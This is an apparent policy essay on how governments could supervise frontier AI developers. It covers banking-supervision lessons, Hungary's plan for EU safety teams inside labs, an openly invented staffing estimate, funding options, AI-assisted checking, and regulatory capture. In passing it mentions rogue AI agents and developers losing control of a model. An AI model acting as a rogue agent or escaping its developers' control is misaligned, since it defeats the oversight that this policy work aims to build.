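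When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks had, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. The supervisors had seen many of the problems but hadn't made the bank fix them in time. The 2008 financial crisis showed that supervisors had studied each bank closely but neglected the risks that arose from the links between banks. They now rely more on "horizontal" examinations, which look at one subject in several banks at once. After the Hugging Face break-in, an AI inspectorate could have sent one team to check every developer's test environments.

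These failures are better known than the successes, because when a supervisor quietly gets a bank to fix a problem, there is no public record of it. The public record therefore can't show how often supervision works.

The Silicon Valley Bank case matters for deterrence. With a permanent team at Larkfield, the inspection probability is close to 100 per cent, so the team has to catch only one violation in ten to make skipping the biology tests unprofitable. But if the team catches half of the violations and settles five out of six of those with a private warning, Larkfield's expected loss is only about $267 million. That is less than the $300 million it gains by skipping the tests, so it skips them. A friendly team with excellent access could therefore deter less than a stern inspector who visits one release in five.

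Frontier AI is more like banking than nuclear power in that most of the evidence is digital and officials can read it elsewhere. Some American bank supervisors work permanently in the banks' offices, but most British ones don't. AI supervisors would need to be on site mainly to test a model's weights without taking a copy away, and to hear what staff say but don't write down.

### Hungary's plan for teams inside the laboratories

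In October 2026 Hungary published an informal discussion paper whose proposals would move the EU some way towards supervision. It proposes a Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST) of EU experts who could work alongside a developer while it builds and tests a model. They could assess the risks and slow or stop the development of a model they judged too risky, according to 444's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026). Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic* reports that the proposals would also make independent evaluators compulsory in frontier laboratories. Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave* adds that Hungary wants the evaluators vetted and security-cleared in advance, and a network of national contact points for cases where a developer loses control of a model.

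Vetting evaluators in advance is a small but useful idea. If a security clearance takes six months, an office that starts looking for evaluators after an incident will have to wait at least that long before they can begin work.

The power to act during development would close the largest gap in the AI Act, which may not apply to a model while the company is only researching and testing it. Granting that power would almost certainly require new legislation. Most frontier laboratories are in the United States, where EU officials can't enter them at will. The EU could make access a condition of selling the model in Europe. But American export controls had already delayed the EU's tests of Claude Mythos Preview for months, and a team trying to stop a training run in California would meet at least as much resistance.

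Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's minister for science and technology, presented the idea again when EU ministers met in Brussels on 1 December. He argued that developers' voluntary commitments are not enough and that governments have to take them over. OpenAI has made the most concrete of those commitments so far. In November it gave Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to models, code and training data inside the company, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Under Hungary's plan, the company would have to let evaluators in, and the EU's experts could intervene as well as report.

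Hungary has some allies in Finland and Estonia, which have asked for an independent European capacity to evaluate the most advanced models, though they also want the EU to invest in building such models itself. Hungary's own record is less encouraging. Naming an authority is much easier than staffing a team that can stop a training run, yet Hungary had not done even that by November 2026. It was one of six countries that had not chosen a national body to enforce the AI Act, 15 months after the deadline, and ten others had made only a provisional choice, according to mitk.am's *ԵՄ երկրները դեռևս չեն կարողանում համաձայնության գալ արհեստական բանականության հարցում* (2026).

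### How many inspectors?

Every number in the following estimate is invented. Its purpose is to show which assumptions matter.

| Invented assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Frontier developers | 12 |
| Major releases per developer each year | 4 |
| Inspectors per release | 3 |
| Weeks per release | 4 |
| Weeks each inspector works in a year | 44 |
| Standing team at each developer | 4 people |

Inspecting the releases takes

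12 × 4 × 3 × 4 = 576 person-weeks,

and 576 / 44 is about 13 people. The standing teams add 12 × 4 = 48, which brings the total to 61. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | For releases | Standing teams | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 48 | 61 |
| 8 releases a year instead of 4 | 26 | 48 | 74 |
| 12 inspectors per release instead of 3 | 52 | 48 | 100 |
| 8 people in each standing team instead of 4 | 13 | 96 | 109 |
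| 15 people in each standing team | 13 | 180 | 193 |
| 48 inspectors per release | 209 | 48 | 257 |

The standing teams account for most of the original total. Adding one person to each team would take 12 more staff, almost as many as all the release inspections require. A government short of staff could therefore start with standing teams at only the four most advanced developers and still inspect every release. That would take 29 people, fewer than the AI Office's safety team has now.

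However, three inspectors can't examine much in four weeks. If each release took 48 people, a dozen for each of four threats, release inspections would need most of the staff and the total would be above 250, in line with the hundreds of auditing staff that Stein and colleagues expect a large jurisdiction to need. Whether an inspectorate needs 60 people or 250 depends mainly on how deeply it tests each model. It could manage with a number in between by testing each release in depth for one threat, chosen at random.

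Releases also aren't evenly spaced. On average, fewer than four of these inspections would be under way at once. But if six developers released models in the same month, the inspectorate would need 18 inspectors instead of 13, though the standing teams could help.

If a fifth of the staff leave each year and each vacancy takes six months to fill, a tenth of the posts will be vacant on average, so the inspectorate needs about 68 posts to keep 61 people at work. Assuming an invented figure of $300,000 a year per post, including overheads, the 68 posts would cost about $20 million a year, excluding computing power and secure rooms.

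### Britain has testers and Brussels has powers

Britain founded its AI Security Institute in November 2023, and by January 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff. Grimm's *Getting frontier access* calls it the best-performing body of its kind and attributes success in hiring mainly to pay, a clear mission, and fast and flexible recruitment. The institute can pay more than the British government usually does and can hire foreigners.

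The AI Office has had more trouble hiring. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* attributes this to low pay, slow procedures and pressure to represent every member state. The office was still looking for a head of its safety unit in March 2026, five months before its enforcement powers began. It also has well over 100 responsibilities, so it has to assign some of its best people to other work.

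The British institute has no statutory power to inspect anyone. Developers let it test their models because they want to, or because refusing would look bad. These voluntary tests have produced useful results. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, some of which led to engineering fixes. Anthropic reported the same month that attacks found by British and American government testers had led it to restructure part of its safeguards. Grimm adds that the institute did much to publicize the hacking abilities of Mythos.

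These examples show that developers will repair faults that competent outsiders find. They are weaker evidence of how a company would act if it profited from hiding something. If Larkfield had skipped its biology tests, it could give the institute less time with the model, offer a weaker version or refuse access, and the institute couldn't fine it. The European Commission, by contrast, can demand a model's weights but has few people who could evaluate them.

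The British government announced another £120 million for the institute on 24 October, four days before the Budget, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If spread evenly over three years, this would raise the institute's budget of £66 million a year by about 60 per cent. The money is part of an AI package of more than £600 million, according to SCL, a British society for technology lawyers. The Budget also provides £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents with rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. Its investigators will eventually need developers' logs, so the lack of legal powers may first become a problem for this unit.

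A government starting from nothing would probably do better to hire technical staff first, as Britain did, and add legal powers second. Britain took about two years to assemble its staff, while the EU has had a law since 2024 and still lacks the people to use it fully. But the government should promise the legal powers early, because specialists may be more willing to join an office that can make decisions.

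### Ways to pay and recruit

The lead times in this table are rough judgements, apart from Britain's two years for hiring.

| Instrument | How soon it helps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Budget grant | Months for money, about two years for a full staff | The next government can cut it |
| Fees on developers | A year or more, since it needs a law | Companies may dispute the bill |
| Special pay scale | Months after a change in the rules | Resentment elsewhere in government |
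| Secondments | Weeks to months | People go home, often to an interested party |
| Contracted experts | Months | Dependence on a few outside groups |
| Shared testing | Months among close allies | Secrets and differing legal standards |
| AI tools | Some now, others uncertain | Unknown errors, and models supplied by the firms |

The American testing centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to N+'s *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, the newsletter AI Central reported. That is a lot for its budget, though the count doesn't show how thorough the evaluations were. A draft bill would have given the centre $100 million a year, but Congress was unlikely to pass it, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not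 get far*.

Fees are more dependable. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates. The hypothetical $20 million, split equally between 12 developers, would cost each about $1.7 million, which Larkfield earns in 22 minutes. Unlike a company that pays a private auditor, Larkfield couldn't choose its inspectors or take its money elsewhere.

The EU charges large online platforms a similar fee under its Digital Services Act, but caps it at 0.05 per cent of a company's worldwide profit, so a platform that makes a loss pays nothing. Copying this cap would be a serious mistake for frontier AI, where a developer can earn billions in revenue but report no profit because it spends even more on chips. A fee based on revenue or computing power would avoid this problem. How the fee is enacted also matters. In September 2025 an EU court annulled the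 fees charged to Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set out the calculation method in the wrong kind of legal act.

Higher pay is probably the best use of extra money. CFG's *AI preparedness robust policy options for Europe* recommends hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay. Raising pay by $150,000 for each of the 68 posts would cost about $10 million a year. In the earlier example, an undetected violation did $400 million of harm, so the raise would pay for itself if it prevented one such violation every 40 years. Even then, salaries would not match what the leading developers pay their best researchers, but not all of the inspectorate's staff need to be at that level.

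Secondments and contracts bring in people faster. An expert on loan from a university or another public body can start almost at once, and goes back with a better understanding of inspection. A person on loan from Larkfield could teach officials how training runs work but shouldn't inspect Larkfield or its rivals. The AI Office has contracted a consortium to supply threat models, benchmarks and frontier model assessments for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*.

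Contracts don't increase the number of experts, however. METR and Apollo Research are both small, and both now have work inside OpenAI. An inspectorate that plans to hire them in a crisis may find that they are busy or have a conflict of interest.

Countries can use their inspectors more efficiently by sharing tests. Ten countries or blocs, including Britain, the United States and the EU, founded an international network of safety institutes in 2024, and Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have since set up their own institutes, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. If two governments split the release inspections in the estimate above, each would need only six or seven fewer people, but if each release took 48 inspectors, each government would need over 100 fewer. Sharing is therefore most useful for deep technical tests and less useful for standing teams, which check whether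 one company obeys one country's law. CEPA warns that governments may instead develop competing standards, in which case developers would face overlapping tests and specialists would repeat work.

### Letting AI do part of the checking

AI tools could help inspectors most with reading. A tool could compare Larkfield's safety report with thousands of pages of test logs, list the claims that have no matching test and flag any result that changed between drafts. If this let each standing team work with three people instead of four, the inspectorate would need 12 fewer posts.

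The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that oversees American brokers, uses algorithms to search trade reports for signs of manipulation, since there are too many for human staff to read. Those reports have a standard format, but AI developers keep their evidence in emails, code and half-finished documents, which are harder to search this way. Regulators could make automated searches easier by requiring a common format for test results and computing logs.

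Officials should test whether the tools work. They could plant known errors in practice documents and measure how many the tool finds, then read a random sample of the files in which it found nothing. Even if the tool finds 80 per cent of planted errors, it could find a much smaller share of real violations if Larkfield learns how it works, because the company can word its documents so that the tool misses them.

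The best models for this work also come from the companies under inspection. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are already giving a British biosecurity programme up to £200 million in credits for using their models. Such a gift may be harmless in biology research, but if an inspectorate relied on Larkfield's model to check Larkfield, the company could change the model, withdraw it or see what the officials were asking. The inspectorate should pay for its tools, run them on its own machines and inspect each developer using another developer's model.

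### When supervisors become too friendly

Supervisors who see the same managers every week may start to share the managers' view of what is reasonable, and may also hope for a job at the company. Regulators call both biases "capture." Capture is a greater danger in supervision than in a one-off inspection because supervisors have more discretion and do much of their work confidentially.

Proposed safeguards include moving supervisors to another company at least every five years, doing more of the work away from the company's offices, and having other officials review a team's decisions. An inspectorate could also examine one subject across all developers at once, divide responsibility between overlapping agencies, or appoint somebody to argue against the team's conclusion. If 12 teams rotated every five years, two or three would change company each year. If each needed six months to learn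 its new company, only about a tenth of the teams would be learning at any time. Replacing members one by one, instead of moving whole teams, would preserve more of what a team knows.

Reviewers should pay special attention to warnings that led to nothing. At Larkfield, the law could require supervisors to record every serious finding and a deadline for the company to fix it. If the company misses the deadline, the case would go automatically to officials who have never worked with the company. This referral would have the greatest effect on deterrence, because it would stop a team of supervisors from quietly settling most of its findings.

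### When supervisors leave

A cooling-off period of several years would stop supervisors from moving directly to a company they oversaw. This would make regulatory capture less likely but recruitment harder. A machine-learning engineer barred from working for any frontier developer for three years could find her skills out of date, so she would have good reason to refuse the government job.

The inspectorate could pay people while they wait. In the estimate, about 12 of the 61 staff leave each year. Paying all of them the full cost of their posts for another year would take $3.7 million, less than a fifth of the invented budget. The rule could also be narrower, covering only the company the person supervised and anyone who decided on penalties.

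An inspector who leaves for an AI company can still do some good there. A former inspector who now works at Larkfield may know better than her colleagues why an auditor needs a complete log, and may tell them when the company is about to break a rule. Departures harm the inspectorate most when people leave in the middle of a case or take its plans for surprise checks with them.

### When officials abuse their discretion

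Officials can also be too harsh, or use their powers for political ends. A government that dislikes a developer could delay its model for months by asking for one more test. Wills wants a clear limit on which companies the supervisors oversee, starting with those that have the most capable models, and a mandate restricted to the gravest risks. Otherwise, officials could gradually take on subjects such as privacy, which other regulators handle better, and have less time for weapons and loss of control.

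The American centre shows how easily politics can affect a small office. The government hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed him within days. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* noted in July that his successor, Chris Fall, had resigned after three months. According to Associated Press reporting carried by N+, the centre then had no permanent head, had stopped publishing its research, and had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials there could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, but a larger budget wouldn't help the public much if nobody outside the White House could see the results.

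The US government also has a largely secret framework for evaluating frontier models. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the government released 132 pages of records after the group Protect Democracy sued for access, but that the records revealed little. Some test questions have to stay secret, but the criteria for stopping a release should be public. Larkfield can't comply with criteria it doesn't know, and unless the public knows them too, it can't tell whether a favoured rival got an easier test.

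A law could give the head of the inspectorate a fixed term and allow dismissal only for serious misconduct. It could also require the inspectorate to give written reasons for every decision to delay a model's release, and to publish them later without the dangerous details. The company could appeal to a court within days. The delay should normally stay in force during the appeal, because a court can compensate the company for lost sales but can't recall a model that somebody has already copied.
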